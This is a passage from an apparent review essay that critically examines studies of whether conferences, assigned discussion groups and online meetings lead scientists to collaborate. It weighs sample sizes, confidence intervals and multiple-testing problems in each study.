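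In an August 2012 draft, *Collocation and Scientific Collaboration*, the researchers reported that sharing a room had a larger effect on previous coauthors and on pairs that included a woman. By 2017 neither difference was statistically significant. The difference for previous coauthors was unlikely to be reliable, because only two of the 19 same-room pairs who applied together had published together before.

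The finding on clinical area is stronger than those two and has a reasonable explanation. But it rests on only 11 pairs, so an organiser should treat it as a hypothesis, especially since shared sessions had no detectable effect in the political science study.

### Neighbouring posters, the same night and the quality of proposals

The researchers also randomised poster positions, so they could check whether people with adjacent posters were more likely to apply together. They found no significant effect. Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that conversation drives collaboration, since neighbours should talk more than people on opposite sides of a room.

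But with posters around the edge of each room, 402 people make only about 400 adjacent pairs. At the same-room rate of 0.28 percent, about one of those pairs would apply together. Doubling that rate would add about one more, which no test could detect.

Attending on the same night had no significant effect either, which is also unsurprising. Only a quarter of same-night pairs shared a room, so eight extra co-applications spread over 26,664 pairs would raise the same-night rate by 0.03 percentage points. The result does suggest that a shared talk and a 15-minute break had no large effect of their own.

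Reviewers, who did not know who had applied, scored applications from same-room pairs about the same as other applications. The scores would probably have been lower if sharing a room had merely pushed people into hasty partnerships, and higher if it had produced unusually good matches. But the 19 same-room pairs submitted only 18 applications, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

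### Everyone attended

Everyone in this experiment attended the symposium, so it can't show the effect of attending. If the talk, the booklet and the deadline led many more people to apply, that would have helped same-room and different-room pairs alike, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the effect. The gain for same-room pairs could also be displacement, with people working with someone from their room instead of someone else.

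The researchers received 224 applications. Each needed at least two investigators, but 148 included only one symposium participant, so most applicants evidently had, or could find, a partner who hadn't attended. If the eight extra pairs displaced other collaborations, the people who lost a collaborator were probably colleagues who hadn't attended either, and the published comparison of pairs doesn't include them.

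According to the World Bank post, one person's room assignment can also change what happens to other people. For example, Ana might apply with Ben unless Carla, who has a more exciting project, is also in the room. Standard methods for analysing experiments assume that this doesn't happen, but that assumption could easily fail in an experiment designed to make people interact.

Boudreau and colleagues reply that competition for partners was probably slight, because so few pairs applied together and people could join any number of applications as co-investigators, although faculty could lead only one pilot grant. That is a fair answer for partners inside the rooms, but writing a proposal takes time, and with five weeks to the deadline, few people would have wanted to write several.

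The setting also makes the result hard to generalize to other conferences. The researchers call it a best case for finding collaborators, because participants worked in the same university system, mostly within a few miles of one another, and could look each other up in an online directory. Strangers from different countries might gain more from sharing a room because they know less about each other. But these participants could also apply for funding that required a partner and had a deadline a few weeks away. Most conferences offer no funding, partner requirement or deadline, and without them a good conversation may not lead to a collaboration.

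### How much one conversation adds

Lane and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, used participants' electronic badges to find out who talked to whom. Two badges registered each other when their wearers faced one another within about a metre, and the researchers counted a pair as having talked if this lasted at least a minute. About a quarter of the badges failed, which left 306 people and 15,817 pairs who attended on the same night.

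According to a 2019 draft by Lane and colleagues, 16.7 percent of same-room pairs talked, compared with 4.6 percent of different-room pairs. The different-room pairs that talked presumably did so before the sessions, during the break or at the end. At the same-room rate, a person in a room with 34 others would have talked to about six of them.

About 35 percent of pairs who had previously coauthored talked at the symposium, compared with 8 percent of other pairs. Because of this strong selection, Lane and colleagues used room assignment as an instrumental variable instead of simply comparing pairs who talked with pairs who didn't.

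They did not publish an estimate of how a conversation affects the chance of a co-application, but it follows from the two studies. Their regressions imply that sharing a room raised the chance of a recorded conversation by 12.8 percentage points. The raw rates differ by 12.1 points. Sharing a room raised the chance of a co-application by 0.118 percentage points. So the effect per conversation is:

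0.118 ÷ 12.8 = 0.0092, or about 0.9 extra co-applications per 100 conversations

Room assignment caused roughly 860 additional conversations, and eight additional pairs applied together, or about one extra co-application per 110 extra conversations. The 95 percent confidence interval, based on the standard error from the main regression, runs from about −0.1 to 2.0 co-applications per 100 conversations.

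The calculation's most important assumption is that sharing a room helped only through the conversations that the badges recorded. If it also helped in other ways, the figure is too high. The badges probably missed some conversations, such as those between people standing side by side in front of a poster. If there were 20 extra conversations for every 100 same-room pairs instead of 13, the figure would fall to about 0.6.

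The calculation also combines two groups, because the co-application figure comes from all 402 participants and the conversation figure from the 306 with working badges. Lane and colleagues found no differences between the two groups in recorded characteristics, as expected if badges failed at random. But the effect on co-applications seems to have been weaker among the 306. Their reported correlation between sharing a room and applying together implies a difference of only about 0.06 percentage points, or about 0.5 co-applications per 100 conversations. With so few co-applying pairs, chance could easily account for the gap.

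Finally, the estimate applies to conversations that happened because two people shared a room, most of whom had not planned to meet. A meeting that someone requested after reading a profile could be worth more, or less if the two would have found each other anyway.

The average may also hide large differences. If the result for clinical areas is right, all eight extra co-applications came from the roughly 100 extra conversations between people in the same area, a rate of seven or eight per 100, and the other 750 or so conversations produced none. That would be a strong reason to choose whom to introduce, but the result depends on the same 11 pairs.

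### Joint papers over the next six years

To see whether the symposium had longer-term effects beyond grant applications, Lane and colleagues counted the papers each pair published together from 2013 to 2018. They left out 2012 to avoid counting work already under way.

On average, sharing a room had no visible effect on joint publication. Same-room pairs wrote 0.007 fewer joint papers per pair than different-room pairs (standard error 0.014). The estimate per conversation is 0.05 fewer joint papers (standard error 0.11). The researchers write that joint publication rose among same-room pairs after the symposium, but their main regression shows no visible difference between the two groups.

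This result doesn't rule out an important effect. The average pair wrote only 0.031 papers together over the six years, and the 95 percent interval for the effect of sharing a room runs from a loss of 0.035 papers per pair to a gain of 0.021. Sharing a room could therefore have raised the number of joint papers by two thirds, or eliminated them, without this study detecting it.

Much of the uncertainty arises because the researchers measured joint work by counting papers, and a few pairs wrote a great many together. The reported mean and standard deviation imply that a joint paper picked at random would come from a pair that wrote about 30 papers together on average. All 15,817 pairs produced only about 490 joint papers, counting a paper once for each pair on it. The result therefore depends heavily on which rooms a handful of very productive pairs were randomly assigned to.

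Lane and colleagues draw their main conclusions from splitting the pairs by how much their fields overlapped. They used clinical areas again, this time with three levels of overlap. Two neurologists overlap completely, while a neurologist and an oncologist don't overlap. A pair overlaps partially when one person's idea spans two areas, such as neurology and endocrinology, and the other person works in just one of them.

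| Overlap of fields | Share of pairs | Change in joint papers per same-room pair | Change in joint papers per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | +0.01 | +0.06 |
| Partial | 1.9% | +0.20 | +1.17 |
| Complete | 12.6% | −0.13 | −0.98 |

The average of about zero therefore combines a gain in a tiny group with a loss in a larger one. The abstract reports the gain as 1.2 more papers for scientists who "share some overlapping interests", which makes the group sound broad.

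The result for pairs with partial overlap is based on about 300 pairs. About 80 of them would have shared a room, and at the usual rate about 13 of those would have talked. Only about 4 percent of the ideas spanned two clinical areas, so every pair with partial overlap includes one of perhaps 13 people. The extra papers in the third column of the table add up to about 16 over six years, and a single prolific partnership could account for all of them.

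The 95 percent interval for the estimate of 1.2 papers runs from −0.2 to 2.6, which includes zero. Lane and colleagues do report a significant result for partial overlap (*p* = 0.036), but that test compares these pairs with same-field pairs, whose estimate is strongly negative. It shows that the two estimates differ, not that conversation helped people whose fields partly overlap.

The loss among same-field pairs is also less certain than it looks. The researchers report an interval from −1.7 to −0.2 papers per conversation, which excludes zero, but their regression table lists a standard error of 0.616, which gives an interval from −2.2 to 0.2. The size of the loss is also hard to believe. Same-field pairs averaged only about 0.13 joint papers over the six years. If conversation reduced a pair's output by nearly one paper, almost all of those papers would have had to come from the one in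 eight pairs who talked only because they shared a room. That is unlikely, because existing partners are the most likely to write together, and they had plenty of other chances to talk.

Chance is a simpler explanation. The whole deficit would appear if about six prolific same-field pairs happened to be in different rooms. In the full experiment, previous coauthors were, by chance, somewhat rarer among same-room pairs. Lane and colleagues report that their results hold when they control for each pair's characteristics. This makes chance a less likely explanation but can't rule it out, because such controls don't identify which pairs would become exceptionally productive.

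### Citations between people in the same field

Lane and colleagues also counted how often the members of each pair cited each other in papers they hadn't written together. Among same-field pairs, sharing a room reduced these citations by 0.40 per pair (standard error 0.165). The confidence interval clearly excludes zero, unlike those for the joint-paper results.

The estimate is a loss of 3.1 citations per conversation. This implies that same-field pairs who talked went on to cite each other −2.2 times on average, which is impossible, so the size of the estimate shouldn't be taken literally. The abstract also says that same-field pairs cite each other "between three and seven times less", but the underlying figures are differences in citation counts, not ratios.

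The researchers attribute the drop to competition. Two people in the same specialty compete for grants, jobs and credit for being first, and a conversation may show them that their projects are uncomfortably similar. They may then avoid drawing attention to each other's work, or change their projects to avoid duplicating it. If they changed their projects, the conversation could have been useful even though it reduced both citations and joint papers.

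This is plausible, but the badges recorded only that two people had talked, not what they said. The citation result also isn't independent support for the result on joint papers, because pairs who often write together tend to cite each other's other work. An unlucky placement of a few partnerships would therefore lower both figures.

### An explanation that changed between drafts

The 2019 draft did not include the finding about partial overlap. It sorted pairs into only two groups, same field or different fields. Lane and colleagues predicted that conversation would lead to more joint papers among people in the same field, because shared training makes it easier to work together. The data did not support this prediction, and the draft's abstract reported that similarity had no direct effect on joint publication.

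In the published article, Lane and colleagues used three levels of overlap and predicted that the middle one would do best, which the data supported. There may be a good reason for the change from the draft, where they had already listed a finer measure of field overlap as a task for future research. Their argument for the new prediction is also sensible. People need some common ground to understand each other, but they have little to add if they know all the same things.

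But a prediction that researchers make after seeing the data is weaker evidence than one they made before. Several ways of dividing pairs would have been reasonable, and each additional option makes a pattern more likely to appear by chance. The published *p*-values don't account for this.

The article also doesn't correct for the number of tests. It measures joint papers, citations and the spread of research topics, and splits each by overlap of fields and by overlap of earlier research topics. Each split has two comparisons, which makes 12 tests of whether similarity changes the effect of sharing a room. Three of the 12 have *p*-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, so the patterns may not all be noise. But the lowest value is 0.024, and the usual correction for 12 tests would require a value below about 0.004.

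The third result is that when two people already shared a moderate number of research topics, sharing a room slightly increased how much each later published on topics the other had worked on before. Among those who talked, such topics rose from an estimated 4.1 to 7.7 percent of their later topics. Pairs with very few or very many topics in common showed no clear change. This fits the idea that people learn most from someone whose work partly overlaps with their own, but the result has the same multiple testing problem.

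The two studies' results are also in tension. Boudreau and colleagues found that sharing a room led people in the same clinical area to apply for grants together, while Lane and colleagues found that it led them to write fewer papers together. Their explanation is that similar people can put a proposal together quickly, but over several years researchers come to prefer partners who know different things.

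That could be true, but it doesn't fit easily with another of their findings. Same-field pairs who applied for the grant together later wrote about 3.7 more joint papers than same-field pairs who didn't. This is only a correlation, and some of those pairs were probably close already. Still, if the room assignment produced eight new same-field co-applications and even a few of them led to papers, joint papers among same-field pairs should have increased.

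The result for grants deserves more weight because Boudreau and colleagues counted each pair once, however much they did together, so no single partnership could dominate. Lane and colleagues could have checked their result in the same way, by testing whether sharing a room changed the chance that a pair published together at all. In the 2019 draft, they recorded whether each pair published together, but they used this only as a control variable.

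## Assigned discussion groups, in person and online

At the Harvard symposium, sharing a room for 90 minutes led to about one extra co-application per 800 pairs. At the Scialog workshops, sharing a half-hour discussion with two or three other people seems to have led to about one per eight pairs. The difference is partly because Scialog pushes people much harder to collaborate than most conferences do.

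The Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA), an American non-profit funder, has run Scialog since 2010. Each in-person meeting lasts three days and brings together about 50 early-career scientists, called fellows, and about ten senior scientists who lead discussions. RCSA assigns the fellows to topical discussions of around ten people and to small groups of three or four. At the end, fellows choose their own teams of two to four and write proposals for seed funding, which five to eight teams receive. Fellows who have worked together before can't join the same team. RCSA's *2020 Scialog NES Conference Booklet* (2020) tells participants that the exchange of ideas matters more than the competition, but nearly everyone enters it.

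In *Dynamics of social interaction*, Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues (2022) analysed the first meeting in each of four Scialog series. They left out later meetings because many fellows return and already know one another. Before each meeting, every fellow rated how well they knew each of the others, from 0 (unaware of the person's research) to 3 (had worked with them). The researchers added the two ratings for each pair to get a prior-knowledge score from 0 to 6.

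| Meeting | Fellows | Average prior knowledge | Proposals (funded) | Pairs who teamed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules Come to Life, 2015 | 52 | 0.91 | 20 (5) | 3.5% |
| Time Domain Astrophysics, 2015 | 49 | 2.1 | 30 (6) | 4.3% |
| Advanced Energy Storage, 2017 | 60 | 0.76 | 35 (6) | 4.2% |
| Chemical Machinery of the Cell, 2018 | 50 | 0.43 | 24 (8) | 4.6% |

The researchers report that 6.3 percent of pairs at the energy storage meeting wrote a proposal together. They seem to have divided by 1,170 pairs, but 60 fellows form 1,770, which lowers the share to 4.2 percent. With that correction, about one pair in 25 did so at all four meetings, compared with about one in 500 at Harvard.

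### Measuring time together

Two people in a group of twelve hear much less from each other than two people in a group of three. To allow for this, *Catalyzing collaborations*, the 2021 preprint of the same study, assumes that everyone in a session speaks for the same amount of time. In a session of *T* minutes with *N* people, each person then listens to the others for *T* − *T*/*N* minutes. Dividing by the *N* − 1 others gives the time spent listening to any one of them:

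(*T* − *T*/*N*) ÷ (*N* − 1) = *T*/*N*

The researchers double this figure so that a conversation between two people counts in full, which makes the effective interaction time 2*T*/*N*. A 30-minute session in a group of four counts as 15 effective minutes, and a 75-minute session in a group of twelve counts as 12.5. A pair's total is the sum across all the sessions they both attended.

Pairs who went on to write a proposal together had 63 percent more effective time than other pairs, a difference of about 7.5 effective minutes. The averages must therefore have been roughly 19 and 12 minutes. Spending half of one small-group session together would be enough to produce the gap.

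The measure comes entirely from the schedule, so it doesn't include meals or coffee breaks, and it counts a fellow who talked for 20 minutes the same as one who said nothing. But it is also less vulnerable to selection than a record of who talked to whom, because the fellows didn't choose their groups.

RCSA put fellows in topical discussions that most of them had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest, and let them name up to two people who were essential to each discussion, so these groups weren't random either. Two fellows who care about battery electrolytes would therefore spend more time together, but they would also be more likely to write a proposal together even without the assigned discussion. The 63 percent figure could reflect the time together, the shared interest, or both.

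The small groups are more informative because familiarity and similarity can't easily explain why their members would team up. RCSA built these groups almost entirely from people who didn't know one another's research, mixed disciplines and methods in most of them, and never put the same two fellows in a small group twice.

### The test against alternative schedules

RCSA assigned the groups with a simulated annealing algorithm, which repeatedly changes an arrangement in search of a better one. The algorithm produced many schedules that met the organisers' criteria about equally well, and the organisers picked one. For one of the four meetings, the researchers combined the 50 best alternatives for the topical discussions with the 50 best for the small groups, which gave 2,500 possible schedules.

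The real schedule gave the pairs who wrote proposals together more time with each other than over 99 percent of the alternative schedules would have. If time together made no difference, the expected figure would be half. The only alternatives that gave these pairs more time had the same small groups as the real schedule and differed only in the topical discussions.

The researchers report a significance level of one in 100,000, but this figure isn't meaningful because their test treats the 2,500 schedules as independent observations, when a computer generated all of them from 50 versions of each type of session. Generating another 2,500 would make the result look more significant without adding information about the scientists. The ranking is a better guide. If the organisers had drawn the schedule by lot, it would have beaten 99 percent of the others about one time in a hundred.

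They didn't choose the schedule at random, and *Catalyzing collaborations* says only that they chose it "based on other criteria". But if small groups had no effect, they could have produced this result only by guessing which strangers would want to work together and picking the schedule that happened to put those strangers in the same small groups. They might have managed this for one or two pairs, but probably not for enough to explain the result. The test is therefore good evidence that small groups affect who teams up with whom, although it comes from a single meeting.

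To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers looked only at pairs who had known nothing about each other's research. Among pairs who shared a small group, 15 percent wrote a proposal together (95 percent interval, 10 to 21). Among pairs who didn't share one but would have under at least one alternative schedule, 1.7 percent did (0.85 to 2.8). The claim that sharing a small group makes collaboration eight or nine times as likely comes from this comparison.

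The margins of error imply that these percentages rest on about 25 collaborating pairs who shared a small group and about 11 who didn't. By a rough calculation, the true ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 17. Even a ratio of 4 would be a far larger effect than the one at Harvard.

### Deciding who, but not how many

At the 2018 meeting, 45 of the 50 fellows joined at least one proposal. Judging by the number of groups, each fellow probably met about eight others in small-group sessions. If the percentages above applied there, a fellow would have had about 1.2 partners among those eight (8 × 0.15) and about 0.7 among the other 41 (41 × 0.017). That total of 1.9 is close to the actual average of about 2.2. On this estimate, more than half of a fellow's partners would have come from the eight people RCSA picked.

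But if RCSA had picked eight different people, the fellow would probably have written a proposal with one of them instead. Almost everyone at a Scialog meeting wants to submit a proposal, nobody can submit one with an old collaborator, and the deadline is at the end of the meeting. This design leads partnerships between fellows to displace one another. Organisers can influence who works with whom, which is valuable if they know which partnerships would be good, but the small groups may not have led to any extra proposals.

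The funding rules might have increased the number of new partnerships, but the comparison can't detect that, because every fellow faced the same rules. To measure the rules' effect, RCSA would have to run some meetings without the grants, or allow existing collaborators to apply together. The fellows might also have used the time to write proposals with colleagues at home, and the study doesn't track those proposals.

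A joint proposal written on the last day of a workshop is also a much weaker sign of collaboration than a joint paper. Most of these proposals don't get funded, and some of the teams presumably never speak again. Zajdela and colleagues didn't report how many teams later published together. They found no significant effect of interaction time on a team's chance of winning funding, but with only 25 funded proposals, they could easily have missed a real effect.

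Small groups also seem to matter less when people already know one another. At the astrophysics meeting, where prior knowledge was highest, the difference in interaction time between collaborators and others wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.063), while prior knowledge clearly predicted who teamed up. The pattern was reversed at the 2018 meeting, where prior knowledge was lowest. Four meetings are too few to establish this, but it makes sense that introductions would help strangers more than people who already know each other.

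### A model with memory

Zajdela and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how a pair's chance of collaborating changes during a meeting. The simplest version is:

d*P*/d*t* = *S* (*I*/*I*ₘₐₓ)(1 − *P*) − *W* *P* (1 − *I*/*I*ₘₐₓ)

*P* is the probability that the pair will collaborate, and *I* is how intensely they are interacting at a given moment, up to a maximum of *I*ₘₐₓ. The first term raises *P* at a rate set by *S* while they are in a session together, and the second lowers it at a rate set by *W* when they are apart.

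Under this equation, two people who stop interacting eventually forget each other completely, so the researchers added a second resting point. The pair is then like a ball in a landscape with two valleys, a lower one for strangers and a higher one for people who remember each other. Interaction flattens the ridge between the valleys. A brief exchange in a large group moves the ball a little way up the slope, and it rolls back afterwards. An intense enough conversation removes the ridge, and if it lasts long enough, the ball reaches the higher valley and stays there.

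If this is right, half an hour in a group of three could be worth more than the same number of effective minutes spread over several large sessions. Organisers would then do better to schedule a few intense conversations in small groups than many sessions in large ones.

The researchers compared their model with seven simpler ones using the Akaike information criterion, which scores models on how well they fit the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. Their model scored best at all four meetings. Its lead was large at the 2017 and 2018 meetings, but at the astrophysics meeting a model that used only prior knowledge did almost as well.

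This is weaker evidence than the schedule comparison. The researchers fitted the parameters separately to each meeting and then evaluated the model on the same meeting, so they didn't test whether it could predict the next one. Small groups also differ from large ones in ways other than intensity. RCSA filled them with strangers from other disciplines, and people may find it easier to speak up in them. A model in which a threshold produces the difference could therefore fit well even if no threshold exists.

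### Groups of three

Many Scialog teams have three members, and an analysis of pairs can't show whether all three need to meet at once. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, a March 2026 paper by Zajdela and Nicholas Landry, examines this question using the same four meetings. It sorts the time that any three fellows spent together into four types and estimates how strongly each type predicts that they will form a team.

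The paper measures time as *T*/*N*, without the doubling, so ten scaled minutes equal half an hour in a group of three. The table shows how much the odds of a joint proposal change with each additional ten scaled minutes. The two middle figures are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Type of interaction | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| All three in the same session | 22 |
| Each of the three pairs met, but separately | 13 |
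| Two of the three pairs met, separately | 7 |
| Only one pair met | 2.4 |

The 22-fold increase starts from a very low base. The model implies that three fellows who never shared a session had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of forming a team, and that half an hour together in a group of three raised this to about 1 in 900.

The figures also don't clearly show that meeting as a group of three works better than meeting in pairs. The coefficients behind the first two rows are 0.31 and 0.26 per scaled minute, and their standard errors are large enough that chance could explain the difference. Meeting as a group does save time, because one session covers all three pairs. In the second row, each pair needs its own session to get its ten scaled minutes.

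Zajdela and Landry say their results aren't causal evidence. They suggest repeating the comparison with alternative schedules for groups of three, which would be a clear improvement. The paper's tiny *p*-values are also too small, because the calculation treats overlapping groups as independent.

### When the meetings moved online

RCSA held its first fully online Scialog in autumn 2020 because of the pandemic. It kept the assigned groups and the proposals, and returned to in-person meetings in spring 2022. *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (*PNAS Nexus*, published online November 2024, January 2025 issue) uses this change to compare the two formats.

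The first dataset covers nine Scialog meetings from 2015 to 2021, four in person and five online, with 573 participants and more than 12,000 pairs. The second covers more than 250,000 pairs of speakers at three March Meetings of the American Physical Society, which are large physics conferences. It has publication records but much less detail about who met whom.

Fellows formed teams at similar rates in both formats. According to RCSA's *Virtual vs. In-Person Conferences?* (2025), this surprised Zajdela. The formats differed in two other respects:

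- Engagement was slightly lower online, where 80 percent of participants submitted a proposal, compared with 88 percent in person.
- Online meetings were about half as effective at building a community. Northwestern Engineering's *Study Reveals Why In-Person Conferences Still Matter in a Virtual World* (2025) explains that people at in-person meetings got to know a larger share of the other attendees.

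Assigned sessions also predicted teams more strongly online than in person. Early figures in Northwestern Engineering's *Are Conferences Worth the Time and Money?* (2022) show that in-person collaborators had spent 1.6 times as much time together in assigned sessions as other pairs, compared with twice as much for online collaborators.

Discussion groups probably had a larger effect online because, as the researchers suggest, fellows had few chances to meet outside the schedule. At an in-person meeting, two fellows who never share a session can still start a project over dinner, which reduces the measured effect of sharing a session. For the online meeting, RCSA organised a "happy hour" on Gather, a platform where people move around a virtual room and talk to whoever is nearby, but not many came after a full day of video calls. More of the online teams therefore had to come from assigned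 groups, even if a half-hour discussion was no more productive than it would have been in person.

*Physics of social interaction at virtual and in-person conferences*, a conference abstract by Zajdela, Abrams and colleagues, concludes that virtual conferences are "better at engineering team formation". That is true only in the sense that organisers have more control over who teams up. Organisers of an online event have to arrange nearly all the introductions through the schedule. At an in-person event, a poor schedule does less damage because people can also meet at lunch.

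### What the pandemic can and can't identify

The pandemic was a natural experiment in one respect, because RCSA moved all its meetings online for reasons unrelated to how likely the fellows were to collaborate.

But many other things changed at the same time. All the in-person Scialog meetings in the comparison took place before the pandemic and all the online ones during it. The topics and fellows were different. RCSA made the online meetings two days long instead of three and gave teams a week afterwards to write their proposals, instead of having them write on the spot. Richard Wiener, who created the programme, also mentions tiredness and a "general malaise". Some of these changes probably reduced the number of teams, while the extra week may have increased it. Similar rates of team formation could mean that the format makes no difference, or that the effects of several differences cancelled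 out.

The 12,000 pairs don't help much in comparing online with in-person meetings. The format varied only between meetings, so the comparison has nine observations. It also has no control group. Difference-in-differences would need a similar series of workshops that stayed in person throughout, and in 2020 there were hardly any.

The comparisons within each meeting don't have this problem, because fellows in the same small group and fellows in different ones attended the same event, in the same format and year. The evidence that assigned groups influence team formation is therefore much stronger than the evidence on whether they influence it more online than in person.

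The online workshops also provide no evidence on the value of meeting at all, because they replaced in-person workshops, whereas nothing replaced the cancelled political science meeting that week. If online and in-person workshops produce equal numbers of teams, both may be very useful, or neither may add much to what the grants would have achieved by themselves.

RCSA also reports that small Scialog meetings were much more effective than large physics conferences at starting new collaborations, whatever the format. This comparison is hard to interpret because the share of pairs who collaborate depends on the size of the meeting. If every attendee finds two new partners, about 4 percent of pairs collaborate at a meeting of 50 people, but only 0.02 percent do at a meeting of 10,000. Scialog also asked attendees to write proposals by the end of the week, and the physics conferences did not.

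In *Catalyzing collaboration through intentional design* (2026), Bennett and Xiao describe another workshop designed to build teams, a three-day hybrid meeting on biomedical computer models with more than 200 participants. They report that it led to over ten new interdisciplinary teams. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of those teams would have formed anyway.

Researchers often say they miss the networking. In one set of survey responses in *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers’ career prospects*, people who preferred only face-to-face conferences left 223 comments, and 84 of them mentioned opportunities to network. This fits the finding on community building. But the comments came only from people who preferred meeting in person, and they don't measure how many collaborations those people lost.

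### Ideas on a video call

Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav isolated the effect of video more cleanly. In *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (2022), they randomly assigned 602 people to work in pairs, either in the same room or over video from separate rooms. Each pair spent five minutes thinking of creative uses for an everyday product and then chose its best idea. Pairs on video came up with an average of about 15 ideas, versus about 17 for pairs in the same room, and fewer of their ideas were creative.

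They found the same pattern in a field experiment with almost 1,500 engineers who worked for a telecommunications company in five countries. But they found no evidence in either setting that people on video were worse at choosing which idea to pursue.

Brucks and Levav also tracked where the laboratory participants looked. Those on video spent more time looking at their partner and less looking around the room. The researchers argue that concentrating on a screen narrows people's thinking as well as their vision, which makes it harder to come up with ideas but not to choose between them.

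This is compatible with the Scialog results. Two scientists on Zoom might be just as likely to decide to work together but have fewer ideas for what to work on. Counting teams wouldn't reveal that loss, though blindly comparing the proposals' originality might. But scientists usually develop a project over months, and a gap of two ideas in a five-minute exercise about household objects may disappear long before they write the paper. Brucks and Levav also gave everyone a partner, so their experiment doesn't test whether people find partners more easily in person.

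### Meeting again and again

Most of this evidence concerns a single event, but many scientific communities bring the same people together year after year. Repeated meetings could matter more, since trust takes time to build, though they are also much harder to study.

*Assessing the impacts of convening experts* (Buehler, Daley and Demes, 2024) examines a programme on cosmology and gravity that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started in the mid-1980s. CIFAR pays for members to meet and gives them small grants for risky ideas, but it doesn't fund most of their research. By May 2022, 93 researchers had taken part.

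For comparison, the researchers identified the roughly 26,000 people who had ever published with a member. They matched each member to one of these people who had first published around the same time and had a similar number of publications and coauthors. They then mapped who had published with whom among the 93 members and, separately, among their 93 matches.

By 2022, the lines between members filled the diagram of the CIFAR network, while the control network remained much sparser. CIFAR members' papers averaged 96 citations, compared with 64 for the controls' papers. After adjusting for field, year and type of publication, the members' papers were cited 3.6 times as often as the world average, and the controls' 2.8 times.

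The members would almost inevitably have a denser network than the controls, whatever CIFAR did. The 93 members belonged to one programme, and its founders had picked many of them because their work fitted together. The 93 controls came from around the world and had no particular connection with one another. Any group of cosmologists who knew each other would have a denser network than that of 93 such people. Some of the founders had already worked together, and the members' network was denser than the controls' before the programme began.

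Buehler and colleagues also matched people on their publications and coauthors over their whole careers, including the decades after members joined CIFAR. If CIFAR helped a member publish 50 more papers, the method would pair that member with a control who had published about as many in total without CIFAR's help. It therefore can't detect an effect on total output, as the researchers recognise, and it may distort the other comparisons. Matching on records from before the member joined would have avoided this.

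The researchers also did not match the groups on earlier citations. CIFAR set out to recruit leading scientists, mostly already established, so their papers might have been cited more even without the programme. Choosing the controls from members' coauthors creates a bias in the other direction. About 15 percent of the publications belong to both groups, which makes the groups look more alike than they are.

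Coauthorship is also weaker evidence of collaboration in this field than in most. The data include several thousand papers with over 1,000 authors each, and the researchers kept all of them. Two members who worked on the same large telescope or detector could be coauthors without ever having spoken.

Even if CIFAR caused some of the difference, its meetings may not have been the reason. In the early years, members moved to Canadian universities from places such as Princeton and Cambridge. Working in the same country, sometimes in the same department, could easily do more for collaboration than a few meetings a year. Two of the study's three researchers had previously worked at CIFAR, though they were independent of it when they wrote the paper and received no funding for the study.

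A more convincing control group would be scientists whom CIFAR seriously considered but didn't admit, or who turned down an invitation, matched to members on their records up to that year. Those scientists would at least have belonged to the same circle as the members when the meetings began.

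## Travel, career stage and gender: who gains from meeting

Most of the effects reported so far are averages, which can hide big differences between participants. Someone who knows nobody in the field has the most people to meet, but someone with a reputation and several friends at the conference may find it easier to turn a conversation into a project. Conferences could therefore narrow or widen the gap between outsiders and insiders.

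### A week at a Gordon Research Conference

*Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) uses attendance lists from 15 Gordon Research Conferences on biology held between 1992 and 1995. At each conference, 80 to 150 scientists spend a week together at a remote site, often a college campus in New Hampshire. They all hear the same talks, and the organisers schedule informal activities for the afternoons. Scientists apply with an abstract, and a committee decides whom to admit.

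The researchers first planned to compare attendees with people the committee had accepted who didn't come. Privacy concerns ruled this out, so they built a control group from Medline, a database of biomedical papers by about nine million researchers. For each of the 1,254 attendees, they looked for non-attendees with the same three main subject keywords in their papers from the previous five years. They then picked the one or two with the most similar experience, publications, coauthored papers and citations. Before the conference, the resulting 2,016 non-attendees had similar records to the attendees, and those records had been changing at a similar pace.

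Chai and Freeman followed both groups from five years before the conference to five years after it. For both groups, they counted papers written with conference attendees. The confidence intervals below come from the published standard errors.

| Papers written with... | Among... | Estimated effect of attending | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| anyone | everybody | +2.1% | −1% to +6% |
| attendees | everybody | −1.8% | −9% to +6% |
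| attendees | people who had written with an attendee before | +19.5% | 0% to +43% |
| attendees | people who had not | +9.4% | +5% to +14% |

The first row fits the results from the cancelled political science meeting, where participants seemed to change whom they wrote with more than how much they wrote. The second row is hard to reconcile with the last two, which split the same people into two groups, because attending seems to help each group but not the full sample. The likely reason is that collaborations end over time. People with earlier ties to the conference wrote fewer papers with attendees as time went on, whether or not they attended. If attendees started with more of these ties, they also had more collaborations to lose. Splitting the sample is a reasonable way to deal with this, but the positive results then depend on the split.

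The researchers added one to each count of papers written with attendees before taking logs, because many people wrote none and zero has no logarithm. The 9.4 percent is therefore a rise in one plus the number of papers. For somebody who would otherwise have written none, that is roughly 0.1 papers a year.

### What matching leaves in

Matching made the two groups alike in their general records but not in their ties to the people at the conference. In one regression, attendees wrote about twice as many papers with other attendees before the conference as their matches did. Looking separately at people with no earlier joint papers helps, but it misses other connections. A professor might bring a new postdoc who hasn't published with her yet, and their first paper would count as a new collaboration. Chai and Freeman reply that attendees who wrote together usually worked far apart, which suggests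 that laboratory colleagues don't explain the result.

Matching does not remove differences in motive, so the researchers used three instrumental variables to predict who would attend: distance from the venue, years of experience and similarity to the average attendee. These would solve the problem only if they affected collaboration solely through attendance, which is hard to believe. Scientists with similar profiles are more likely to work together whether or not they go to a conference. Thirteen of the 15 conferences were in New Hampshire or Rhode Island, so living near the venue usually meant living near Boston, where there are many biologists to write papers with.

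With instruments, the estimate for people without earlier ties fell from a 10.5-fold increase to 9.4 percent. The researchers argue that this shows the instruments removed a lot of selection, but the two estimates could describe almost the same gap, because the first is for the number of papers and the second is for one plus that number. If non-attendees wrote 0.01 papers a year with attendees, and attendees wrote 0.1, the number of papers would be ten times as high for attendees, while one plus the number would be only 9 percent higher.

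Chai and Freeman say that part of the pattern reflects selection. The Dagstuhl study, which did compare attendees with invited people who stayed away, found no lasting rise in collaboration. A week at a Gordon conference may do more than a Dagstuhl seminar, but Chai and Freeman's weaker control group could also explain the difference.

### Junior scientists, neighbours and old coauthors

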